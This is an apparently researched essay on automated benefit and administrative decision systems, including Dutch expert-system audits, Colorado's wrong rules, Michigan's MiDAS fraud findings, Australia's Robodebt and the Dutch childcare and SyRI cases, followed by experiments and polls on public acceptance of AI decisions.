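The housing program made no errors of content because its rules, though complicated, left nothing to judgement. Given the right facts, it could calculate the amount by following fixed steps. All 16 errors of wording were failures to give adequate reasons. IHS assembled its letters from standard paragraphs, a few of which left out steps in the reasoning and so made the grounds incomprehensible. A letter might, for instance, state a tenant's income and then her allowance without explaining how they were connected. Three of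 the five procedural errors occurred because the program failed to verify data when the law required it. The other two were typing mistakes by officials, which did not change the amount.

General assistance involved much more judgement. Of the 16 errors on partly supported tasks, 11 were failures to give adequate reasons. MR-ABW's draft letters gave only some of the grounds, or set out a calculation with important steps missing, and officials did not correct them, though they could have. The other five errors concerned sanctions. The law required officials to consider certain circumstances before cutting a claimant's benefit. The program drafted the sanction but did not help officials weigh those circumstances, and they skipped that step.

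On tasks where the program gave no support, officials made eight errors, of which two concerned content, one wording and five procedure. The only error on a fully supported task went against a parent with a child under five. The parent was entitled to have part of their earnings ignored. The program contained this rule, but the official had probably answered one of its questions wrongly. The manager of the municipality's social security department agreed with the findings.

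The error counts, 21 in 200 decisions and 25 in 30, do not show that removing the officials makes decisions eight times better. The housing program had the easier task, the second sample was small and came from one town, and a single decision could contain several errors. Neither audit included a group of officials working without a program, so MR-ABW's users might have done even worse by themselves.

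Groothuis concludes that errors occur especially where a system gives limited support, because users rely on it too much and stop using their own knowledge. The sanctions cases support this well. An official writing from scratch would have had to think about why she was cutting someone's benefit, whereas the draft let her feel she had finished. But the housing audit does not fit the conclusion, since 19 of its 21 errors occurred on tasks that IHS fully supported. There the program was at fault, and no official was in a position to notice.

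The perfect score on content should also be interpreted cautiously. Suppose IHS had contained a mistake affecting one household in a thousand, perhaps those with a lodger who moved out halfway through the year. It would have produced about 1,000 wrong amounts in twelve months, yet a random sample of 200 would have had roughly an 82 per cent chance of missing them all. Clerks make more mistakes than this, but usually different ones, while a program repeats the same mistake for everyone in the same position. Repeated errors of this kind proved very costly for several governments after 2004.

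Missing reasons matter even when the amount is correct, because the tenant can check it only by following the calculation. Without the calculation, she has to trust the ministry or appeal without knowing whether it made a mistake. If the 200 cases were typical, about 80,000 households received such a letter that year. The standard paragraphs would have been easy to improve, and AI can now write much fuller ones, though they may not give the real grounds for the decision.

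### From the caseworker to the system designer

In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis examined what happens to officials' discretion in agencies like these in "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies". They looked mainly at student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands, and described how such agencies developed in three stages.

In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet the public, study the papers and use their own judgment, within the law, to decide. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle each case but enter the facts into a program that does much of the deciding, as MR-ABW's users did. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer runs almost the whole process. For a minor speeding offence, for example, a camera photographs the car, a computer finds the owner in a register, and a fine arrives by post. The remaining staff design and maintain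 the system, manage it, or answer questions from the public.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that in the last stage, discretion moves to the people who turn the law into a program. Suppose students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and one student spends four nights a week in a rented room and three at her parents' home. A caseworker could ask her questions and then decide, but a system designer has to decide beforehand for every such student, perhaps by using the address in the population register. It is possible that nobody will think of this as a policy decision, and the designer may never meet a student it affects.

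Bovens and Zouridis saw advantages in having software decide cases instead of officials. A program cannot take a dislike to an applicant, and it treats people in Groningen and Maastricht alike. But they worried that the software would be too rigid and would leave a gap in democratic control, because parliaments and courts were used to supervising the officials who decided cases and paid much less attention to the people who wrote software. They wanted agencies to publish the decision trees their systems used and to have a way to make exceptions for people whom the rules treated harshly.

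Their account fits IHS very well but MR-ABW less well, because the officials there still had discretion over sanctions and failed to use it. The British manual also shows that some discretion had moved away from caseworkers before the computer arrived.

Publishing the decision trees would have helped with the student's grant, since she or a lawyer could have found the rule about addresses and challenged it. It would have helped less with the tenants' incomprehensible letters, because most of the tenants could not have read a decision tree either. Any tenant could appeal, but a successful appeal would have corrected only her own letter. Unless someone told the designers, IHS would have printed the same paragraph for the next tenant.

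## Since 2004: Automated benefit systems that wronged claimants

In September 2004 Colorado moved food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) onto a single computer program, which made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions over the next three years. Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands later had worse scandals, in which governments accused people of fraud they had not committed or demanded money they did not owe. The technology was mostly no more advanced than the Dutch expert systems of the 1990s. Those systems calculated what to pay people, but the Michigan, Australian and Dutch governments used the later programs to find money they could take back.

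### Colorado's wrong rules

Colorado's own programmers translated the law into decision tables, and the contractor EDS built the software that applied them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron used the state's lists of corrections to identify more than 900 wrong rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer if their income exceeded a limit that neither federal nor state law had set. Newspapers reported the error in 2005, and the state took about two years to correct it. Some mistakes favoured claimants, such as one that gave food stamps to students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. The software also included a question about whether food-stamp applicants were beggars, and Citron could not find out who had added it.

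Programmers who do not know the law well may simplify it without noticing. Citron gives the example of a federal rule that limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions, which refer to others. A program that applies the limit without the exceptions is harsher than the law Congress passed. Careful testing would catch this, but EDS did not check whether Colorado's rules complied with the law, and the pilot lasted only twenty days.

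Caseworkers still reviewed and approved the program's decisions. Citron attributes much of their failure to stop its errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it, and that probably explains some of the failure. But many Colorado caseworkers knew the program was wrong and had no proper way to overrule it, so they typed in false facts to make it produce the right answer. Officials issued 5,943 pages of instructions for working around its faults.

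A claimant who lost her benefits in Colorado could ask for a hearing, but the automated system kept no record of the rules it had applied, so she could not tell whether it had her facts or the law wrong. Lawyers brought a class action for people whose benefits the state had delayed, reduced or stopped. The federal government, which had paid for food stamps that Colorado issued by mistake, got redress more easily. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), the state repaid it $9.4 million in 2008.

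Colorado kept the system. The Georgetown researchers report that a moderately complex application could take a county worker through 80 screens. The consultancy Deloitte has maintained the program since 2018, at a cost of at least $315 million by mid-2025, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly ordered a redesign by July 2028. The new technology must be built on open standards, and the state rather than a supplier must control its direction.

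Indiana's failure came more from privatisation than from programming. In 2006 the state gave a group of companies led by IBM a ten-year contract, worth more than $1 billion, to run much of its welfare administration through call centres and scanned documents. Papers went missing, and the state turned down many applicants for "failure to cooperate", often without telling them which document it lacked. Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009, and in 2012 its supreme court held that the state's denial notices explained too little to satisfy due process. Courts later awarded the state $78 million in damages from IBM.

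### Citron's due process argument

American law protects people from official mistakes in two main ways. An agency making a general rule normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. When it takes a benefit away from one person, it has to tell her why and give her a chance to be heard. Citron argues that automated systems make rules and decide individual cases at the same time, without the safeguards for either. Colorado's income limit for cancer patients was in effect a new rule, but nobody published it for comment. Each woman encountered it as a decision about her own case, and a hearing would concentrate on her circumstances rather than on the limit itself.

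The test courts use to decide how much procedure a person should get makes this worse. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, they weigh what the person stands to lose, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, against what the safeguard would cost the government. Suppose a faulty rule costs a family $100 a month, and an expert would charge $60,000 to find the fault in the code. In a hearing about that family, spending $60,000 to save $1,200 a year looks absurd. But if the same fault affects 3,000 families, the expert costs $20 per family. Citron wanted courts to count the benefit to everyone the correction would help.

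She also wanted systems to record the facts and rules behind every decision, and hearing officers to explain why they relied on a computer's answer. Under her proposal, agencies would publish the source code, test it against invented cases written by independent experts before launch and whenever the policy changed, and not automate decisions that call for discretion. Lawyers have since taken up parts of the argument. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) lists due process and the lack of public comment among the grounds on which disabled Americans can contest such systems.

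Her proposals suit Colorado well. Officials there presumably wanted the program to follow the law, and independent tests would have exposed hundreds of places where it did not. The proposals would have helped less in Michigan and Australia, where the programs largely did what senior officials intended.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could accuse a person of fraud, judge the accusation and collect the money without any official looking at the case. The process worked roughly as follows:

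1. The program compared claimants' records with employers' records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, so it spread the total evenly over the weeks. As the court text on vLex describes, this could flag someone who had truthfully reported no income in some of them.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to reply. One of the questions asked whether she had intentionally given false information.
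3. A decision tree classed certain answers as fraud. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it did the same if she failed to return the form.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

The agency was supposed to prove fraud before punishing anyone. Its questionnaire in effect required claimants to prove they had been honest, sometimes about weeks long past, and the agency treated a failure to reply as an admission of fraud. Many claimants never saw the questionnaire, because the agency had sent it to an online account they had stopped using when they found work.

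Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits between September 2013 and March 2014. As the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts, the agency told him in December 2014 that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it reviewed what he had submitted and found that he had been entitled to the benefits. It later returned the money.

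Bauserman's case was typical of the automated findings. Michigan Public (2016) reported that a state review of more than 22,000 of them found 93 per cent to be wrong. The fund that received penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then checked about 28,000 more fraud cases and by May 2017 was overturning almost half of them, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

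The way the program handled wages was partly to blame, but people decided that an unanswered form should count as fraud, and they heard objections. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes their roles. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that his superiors ignored him. He also admitted that he had never reviewed whether certain forms were legally sufficient. Around August 2015 the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic judgments switched off after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. A few weeks later the US Department of Labor told her that a computer may not make a finding of fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit, and Geskey later drafted a letter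 making the same argument.

Appeals to a judge were slow to expose the problem. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the backlog of all unemployment appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, and that judges sided with the agency in only 21 per cent of the cases that did not involve fraud. That record gave the agency good reason to examine its methods, but nothing forced it to, because each ruling covered only one person's money.

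The lawsuits took most of a decade. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages if it violated their constitutional right to due process and they had no other adequate remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number affected at about 40,000. But only people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 could join the case, according to the state's settlement announcement (State of Michigan, 2022). About 3,000 people qualified, and they shared $20 million after a court approved the settlement in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The average was less than $7,000 each before lawyers' fees.

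The officials paid nothing in the federal case. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Geskey and Moffet-Massey because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. The district court had earlier found enough evidence against two of the contractors, FAST and CSG, for a jury to consider whether they had helped cause the harm.

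### Robodebt and the averaging error

Australia made the same mistake with wages on a much larger scale. The scheme known as Robodebt began in 2015 as a way to save money. According to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services proposed it, and the minister for social services put it forward as a budget measure. It compared the earnings people had reported to the department with tax records to find welfare overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

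Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based their benefit on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office often had only a total for the year. The department therefore divided the total by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. She earns A$26,000 in the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100.

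| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she reported | nothing, as she was not on benefit | A$0 |
| What averaging assigned to her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$550 |
| Benefit allowed by the average | not relevant | A$100 |

All 13 of her reports were true, but they look false when compared with the average. The department would calculate that it had overpaid her by A$450 each time, or A$5,850 in total, and it could add a 10 per cent recovery fee. If she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, the average would have been right. As the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford wrote in The Conversation, the method assumed that many people on benefits had stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for casual workers, especially students, because the academic year does not match the tax year.

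Robodebt's computer averaged incomes correctly, but the department was wrong to use the averages as evidence of debts. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, but they had generally asked employers for details first, and had managed about 20,000 reviews a year. By late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 a week. Although the law required the government to prove that a claimant owed money, the department left claimants to disprove the debt with payslips from up to seven years before, perhaps from businesses that had since closed. If they could not find the payslips, it used the average.

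Officials had reason to know this was unlawful. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow a debt to be based on averaged income, but the scheme went ahead without a change in the law. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaged debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that neither these decisions nor several official inquiries stopped the scheme. The tribunal's decisions at that level were unpublished and set no binding precedent. Because the department did not appeal, no higher court had to rule on the method, and the department could keep sending the same demand to thousands of others after cancelling one person's debt.

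In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, which declared the debt unlawful. By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia counts more than 500,000 victims, which probably includes people who received a demand but never paid. A settlement in 2020 was valued at A$1.2 billion, but nearly all of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation.

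The royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a retired chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She had expected to find out how "such a patently unreliable methodology" could become part of a government scheme, but her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), shows that she was more startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence. Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complicated and recommended raising welfare payments instead. One welfare group rejected that view when SBS asked for reactions.

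Consequences for those responsible came slowly. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two heads of department, had broken the civil service's code of conduct, though it could not punish people who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it, then reversed course in February 2025 after a finding that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. That September the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. Lawyers had reopened the case using evidence from the royal commission that officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

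### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, most of the harm came from the law and from how judges read it. The tax authority paid working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checked whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 a program that learned from past cases gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. A non-Dutch nationality could raise the score. Amnesty International investigated the program in 2021 and found that the officials received no explanation of why a family had scored highly. They would have a poor basis for an impartial inquiry, because they would know only that the program had rated the family as high risk.

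The tax authority applied the rules so that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit. Suppose childcare cost a family €12,000 a year, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents had receipts for only €1,700 of their €2,000 share. If the benefit had been reduced in proportion to the costs they could prove, they would have owed €250. Instead, they had to repay all €10,000. Many families had to repay several years of benefits at once. If the authority decided that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused them the usual repayment plan.

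Parents had to prove every payment, often without knowing what they had failed to show. Some asked for their files and received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. Parliament and the judges both bear some of the responsibility. Parliament had demanded toughness in 2013 after news that a Bulgarian gang was defrauding the benefits system. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, then abandoned it in October 2019 although parliament had not changed the law, so the harsh reading had evidently been a choice.

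The risk program was only partly responsible for this. The best-known victims, some 300 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven, came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating the agency. The team stopped the families' benefits before it had evidence against each of them. Even without the program, the law would have ruined families over a missing receipt. Officials used the program to help choose which families to examine, which made the victims more likely to be immigrants.

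A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, members of parliament and judges as well as the tax authority. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. The state promised each wronged family at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Working out their actual losses has taken years, which delayed full settlement for many. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The data protection authority later fined it €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality, but the money stayed within the state.

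### What the SyRI judgment required

In February 2020, while the childcare scandal was still emerging, a court in The Hague ruled against another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI combined records on work, taxes, property, housing, benefits and other subjects to identify people who might be committing fraud. Its "risk reports" marked people as worth investigating, and officials then had to find out whether those people had done anything wrong.

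The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) traces the method back to projects such as one in 2005 that compared the water consumption of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with their declared living arrangements. A woman who uses little water at her registered address may be secretly living with a partner, or she may be looking after her mother in another town. Between 2008 and 2014, 22 fraud projects used SyRI or its forerunners, and nearly all the completed ones focused on particular neighbourhoods. The authorities did not tell people individually that they were the subject of a risk report, though they could find out by asking.

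Civil liberties groups, a trade union and two writers challenged the legislation. The government would not disclose how the risk model worked, arguing that fraudsters could then avoid detection. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But it held that a state using such technology has a special responsibility to balance the benefits against the intrusion into private life, as Article 8 of the Convention requires. The court ruled against SyRI because its use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Neither the judges nor the people living in poor and immigrant neighbourhoods could check the model or rule out that it discriminated against those neighbourhoods.

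The ruling therefore left the government free to try again with a system that outsiders could examine. The claimants won because the state could not show that its safeguards were adequate. They did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, which would have been almost impossible without access to the model. The parents in the childcare cases, by contrast, had to prove everything. The government did not appeal. OpenGlobalRights called the judgment a clear victory for residents of the targeted neighbourhoods and expected it to have influence far beyond the Netherlands.

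### Whether the old offices were fairer

Defenders of automation can fairly object that benefit offices made mistakes long before they had such programs. In Michigan's final count, the agency overturned 85 per cent of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself and 44 per cent of those in which staff had taken some part. Findings that involved staff were therefore often wrong too, but the staff were working with the program's flags and questionnaires, so the figure does not show how often they would have been wrong without it.

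Colorado is one of the few places where error rates can be compared before and after automation. Its food-stamp error rate rose from about 2.93 per cent before the new system to 7.42 per cent in 2005, the year after the launch, when the national rate was 5.48 per cent. The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting damage, because a new system's first year is likely to be its worst. State auditors also found at least one error in 72 per cent of a sample of food-stamp applications, though many of these errors presumably made little difference to the payment. Citron gives error rates of 6.82 per cent for Texas, after it introduced its own troubled system, and 2.96 per cent for Pennsylvania, where people could also use an automated system to see what they might qualify for. Automation does not always lead to more mistakes. Groothuis found no wrong amounts in the Dutch housing program she audited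 in the 1990s.

The defenders' other main argument is that a program normally treats people in the same position alike, while different caseworkers may not. Citron grants this, and suggests that coding mistakes tend to help some people and hurt others, while a prejudiced official keeps hurting the same group. Colorado's mixture of errors fits that pattern, but the Dutch risk score consistently counted foreign nationality against people, and averaging was consistently hard on anyone with irregular work.

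Some automation has helped people. In 2010 Louisiana used its food-stamp records to enrol more than 10,000 uninsured children in Medicaid without making their parents fill in a separate application. Louisiana and Michigan used similar data and fairly simple rules, but differed mainly in who bore the cost of a mistake. If a Louisiana family's records were out of date, a child probably got health insurance she did not quite qualify for, whereas an error by Michigan's MiDAS system took part of someone's wages.

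Governments often automated to save money, which also left fewer people to correct the systems' mistakes. Florida cut its welfare department's workforce by 43 per cent after automating benefits. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), by Citron and the law professor Ryan Calo, attributes the trend to agencies' lack of resources and desire to contain costs. Ho, Martin and colleagues, in *Evaluation as Due Process*, put more weight on legislators, who for decades denied agencies the legal flexibility and technical resources to modernise properly. On this view, the remedy is a better-equipped civil service, and returning to paper would only restore the old delays. That seems right for Colorado, but lack of money does not explain why Australian ministers and officials ignored advice that their scheme was illegal.

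### Why these cases reached the public

The public hardly encountered OGAS or Cybersyn, but Robodebt victims received letters addressed to them by name, demanding a specific sum of money. From the end of 2016, Australians compared these letters online under the slogan "Not My Debt" and discovered that thousands of others had received them too.

The uniformity that made these programs so harmful also made them easier to challenge in court, because a court that rejected the formula behind all the debts in effect rejected every debt that rested on it alone. But somebody first had to get past the settlements and unpublished rulings to a court whose decision would apply beyond a single case.

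Public recognition of these wrongs still took years. Many claimants assumed that the mistake was their own, or were ashamed that the government had called them cheats. Neighbours who had never claimed a benefit had little reason to doubt the accusation, and politicians could win votes by promising to pursue welfare fraud. Journalists, legal aid lawyers and a few persistent members of parliament made many of the connections between one family's story and the next. The Australian royal commission's online broadcasts later drew 686,161 viewers in total.

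Despite its name, Robodebt was largely a decision by ministers and civil servants, and its victims mostly understood this. They demanded refunds, apologies and the names of those responsible. Opposition to the technology itself was clearest among the groups that sued over SyRI. Public anger did not necessarily drive the politicians in charge from office. Australians re-elected their government in May 2019, six months before the court ruling and after more than two years of press reports about false debts. In the Netherlands, Rutte's party won the most seats in the election of March 2021, two months after his government resigned over the childcare scandal, and he stayed on as prime minister.

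## 2018–2026: What experiments show about public acceptance of machine decisions

People who received Robodebt letters were angry about false debts, so we can infer little from their anger about how they would have felt if the computer had calculated the debts correctly. Since about 2018, researchers have studied such questions with experiments. They describe a decision to several groups of people, vary one detail between groups, such as whether a person or a machine made the decision, and compare their reactions.

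### A European budget divided by AI

In April 2019 two German researchers, Starke and Lünich, asked 572 people to read a short text about how the European Union divides up its annual budget (*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, 2020). Everyone saw the same pie chart of the spending, but one group read that EU politicians decided, as they do now, another that an AI system would decide alone, and a third that AI would make proposals for politicians to pass. People then rated the process and the budget on five-point scales covering the three usual grounds for accepting a decision: having a say, fair procedure and good results.

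| Compared with politicians alone | AI alone | Effect size (r) | AI proposes, politicians decide | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say | −0.49 | 0.25 | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| The procedure is fair | −0.35 | 0.15 | no clear difference | 0 |
| The budget will reach its goals | −0.22 | 0.11 | no clear difference | 0 |
| I accept the decision | −0.35 | 0.15 | no clear difference | 0 |

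An effect size of 0.1 usually counts as small and 0.3 as medium, so these effects are modest. But AI alone scored lowest on every measure. Although the budget was identical, people thought AI less likely than politicians to achieve goals such as protecting the environment, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The politicians averaged only 1.90 out of 5 on giving citizens a say, and AI scored even lower. The combination also scored lower than the politicians alone, which is odd because the politicians still had the last word. Perhaps people suspected that the politicians would pass whatever the system proposed.

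The participants were volunteers from a German research panel, and nearly 60 per cent had a university-level education, so they did not represent Europeans in general.

### Accuracy, appeals and a human decision-maker

Starke and Lünich varied only who made the decision, so their experiment could not show whether people would accept an AI that made fewer mistakes, or one whose decisions they could appeal. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, varied the error rate and the right to appeal separately, though for job applications and not for government. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which of each pair they would rather have judge them. They assigned each system's features at random to measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

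| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 29 |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 29 |
| AI screens applicants first, then a human decides | 26 |
| A human looks again at a rejection on request | 16 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 13 |
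| The system explains its decision | 13 |
| An independent body checks it for bias | 7 |

Adding a human affected job seekers' choices about as much as preventing 20 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants, even though nobody had told the job seekers that the human would make the system more accurate.

The researchers also tested whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes. If a system wrongly rejects ten of 100 qualified job applicants, appeals can correct at most ten mistakes, and if it wrongly rejects 30, they can correct up to 30. Someone who cared only about mistakes should therefore value the appeal much more in the second case, but the job seekers valued it about equally in both. The same was true of the bias check and the right to ask for a human from the start. The test was inconclusive for human involvement in the decision itself.

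Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people value such procedures partly for their own sake. They may be right, but the descriptions omitted how often appeals succeeded, and few people taking an online survey will work out how much an appeal would help at a given error rate.

Similar features matter when the government decides. Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, asked 1,213 American adults to judge proposals for using algorithms in government programmes. People found a proposal more acceptable if it offered explanations, notice, a hearing and human involvement, close to what Danielle Citron had demanded on legal grounds. Accuracy mattered most when people judged how efficient the algorithm was, but the policy area mattered most when they judged whether it was fair or acceptable.

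Evidence from Britain suggests that offering appeals may not make people more willing to accept AI decisions. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked 1,462 people whether a public servant or an AI program should decide claims for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The AI was often faster but wrongly rejected more people. Some participants also read that claimants could seek redress for an unfair rejection. These participants believed that redress was available, but it made no clear difference to their preferences.

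The difference in design may explain the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues' job seekers often saw a system with an appeal beside one without, which draws attention to the difference. The British participants had no such comparison, and many may have assumed that a government office would hear appeals anyway. If so, people would give the government little credit for offering an appeal, even though they would miss it if it were taken away.

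*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how people responded to descriptions of AI in British tax offices, welfare offices and bail decisions. Descriptions that emphasised efficiency increased trust in the government but reduced people's sense of control. Descriptions emphasising that nobody could properly assess the AI's decisions, that the government could no longer manage without it, or that citizens could not challenge it sharply reduced both. The paper warns of "failure by success", in which early savings lead governments to rely on AI until the public notices what it has given up. However, people might be just as unhappy about a human official whom nobody could challenge.

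### Polls that seem to favour AI over politicians

In 2021 newspapers reported that most Europeans wanted AI to replace their politicians. The claim came from a poll by Spain's IE University, announced in *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* reports that 51 per cent favoured "reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm". Support was above 60 per cent among people aged 25 to 34.

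This question combines two proposals, so someone who thinks their country has too many politicians could easily answer yes without having any particular view of algorithms. Agreeing to give an algorithm some seats is also much less than agreeing to replace the government. Two years earlier, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) found that only a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running the country. The difference probably reflects the wording more than a change in opinion.

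Surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that asks people around the world about AI, have produced an even wider range of answers. In its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) reports that chatbots also ranked above civil servants, and that only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher. But when the organisation asked whether AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives, 37 per cent agreed. The organisation seems to have mixed up the two questions in *Democracy and AI*, a review of its own year, which attaches the 58 per cent to the question about better decisions.

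In a later survey, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community's decisions to be made.

| What people considered | Share choosing or agreeing |
|---|---|
| I trust AI chatbots more than my elected representatives (2025) | 58% |
| AI could make better decisions for me than elected representatives (later survey) | 37% |
| I would most like AI to help me understand the issues while I decide (later survey) | 50% |
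| I would most like a human to decide for me (later survey) | 8% |
| I would most like AI to decide for me (later survey) | 4% |

A person could give all these answers without much contradiction. She may trust a chatbot to explain a tax form and think it would set taxes more sensibly than her member of parliament, but still want to vote on taxes herself. The 4 per cent is also weak evidence that people especially dislike AI, because almost as few wanted a human to decide for them, which was the option most like ordinary representative government.

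The higher the stakes, the less people wanted AI. For everyday administrative decisions, 45 per cent wanted help from AI and 27 per cent wanted it from a human. But even if AI decided more accurately than humans, 71 per cent thought it should never set a criminal sentence and 66 per cent thought it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

Two-thirds of the participants were under 35 and all took surveys online, so they were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. Even so, the share who thought AI could decide better, 37 per cent, was only slightly higher than the 35 per cent of Canadians who said in 1971 that computers could make some important decisions better than people. The questions and samples differ too much to show that opinion has stayed the same, but the results give little reason to think it has changed much.

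Elections offer a rough check on what people tell pollsters. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists several attempts to promote an AI politician, in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan, and finds that they attracted more attention from the media than from voters. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" did worse at a later election than at the first and got only 516 votes in 2022. However, small parties and novelty candidates usually do badly, so these results may reflect the campaigns as much as voters' views of AI.

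### Winners and losers

People tend to think well of a process that gives them what they want, so legitimacy matters most among those who get a decision they dislike and have to live with it. Political scientists call their acceptance of such decisions "losers' consent".

Average acceptance can hide low acceptance among people who are refused. Suppose a benefits office approves nine claims in ten, and 90 per cent of successful claimants accept the decision whether an official or a computer makes it. Among rejected claimants, 60 per cent accept a refusal from an official, but only 40 per cent accept one from a computer. Switching from officials to the computer would then lower overall acceptance only from 87 to 85 per cent, although it would cut acceptance among rejected claimants by a third.

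An experiment has to assign both the outcome and the decision-maker at random to separate their effects. It can then compare people a computer decided against with people an official decided against.

*AI-Based Decision Making* (2026), by Esch, Fares and colleagues, examined real decisions affecting 329 German students in 39 university courses, who received topics for their presentations and projects. Some students heard that their lecturer had allocated the topics, and others that an AI had. The same simple algorithm made every allocation, and the lecturers took a break of two or three minutes to make their supposed role convincing. How fair the students thought the process was, and how much they trusted it, depended on how much they liked their topic and not on who had supposedly made the decision.

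This is good evidence that people can be indifferent to who makes a minor decision. It is weaker evidence that the outcome caused their approval, because the researchers asked students how favourable their topic was instead of assigning good and bad topics at random. Annoyance with the process may have made some students like their topic less. An unwelcome presentation topic is also easier to forgive than losing a government benefit.

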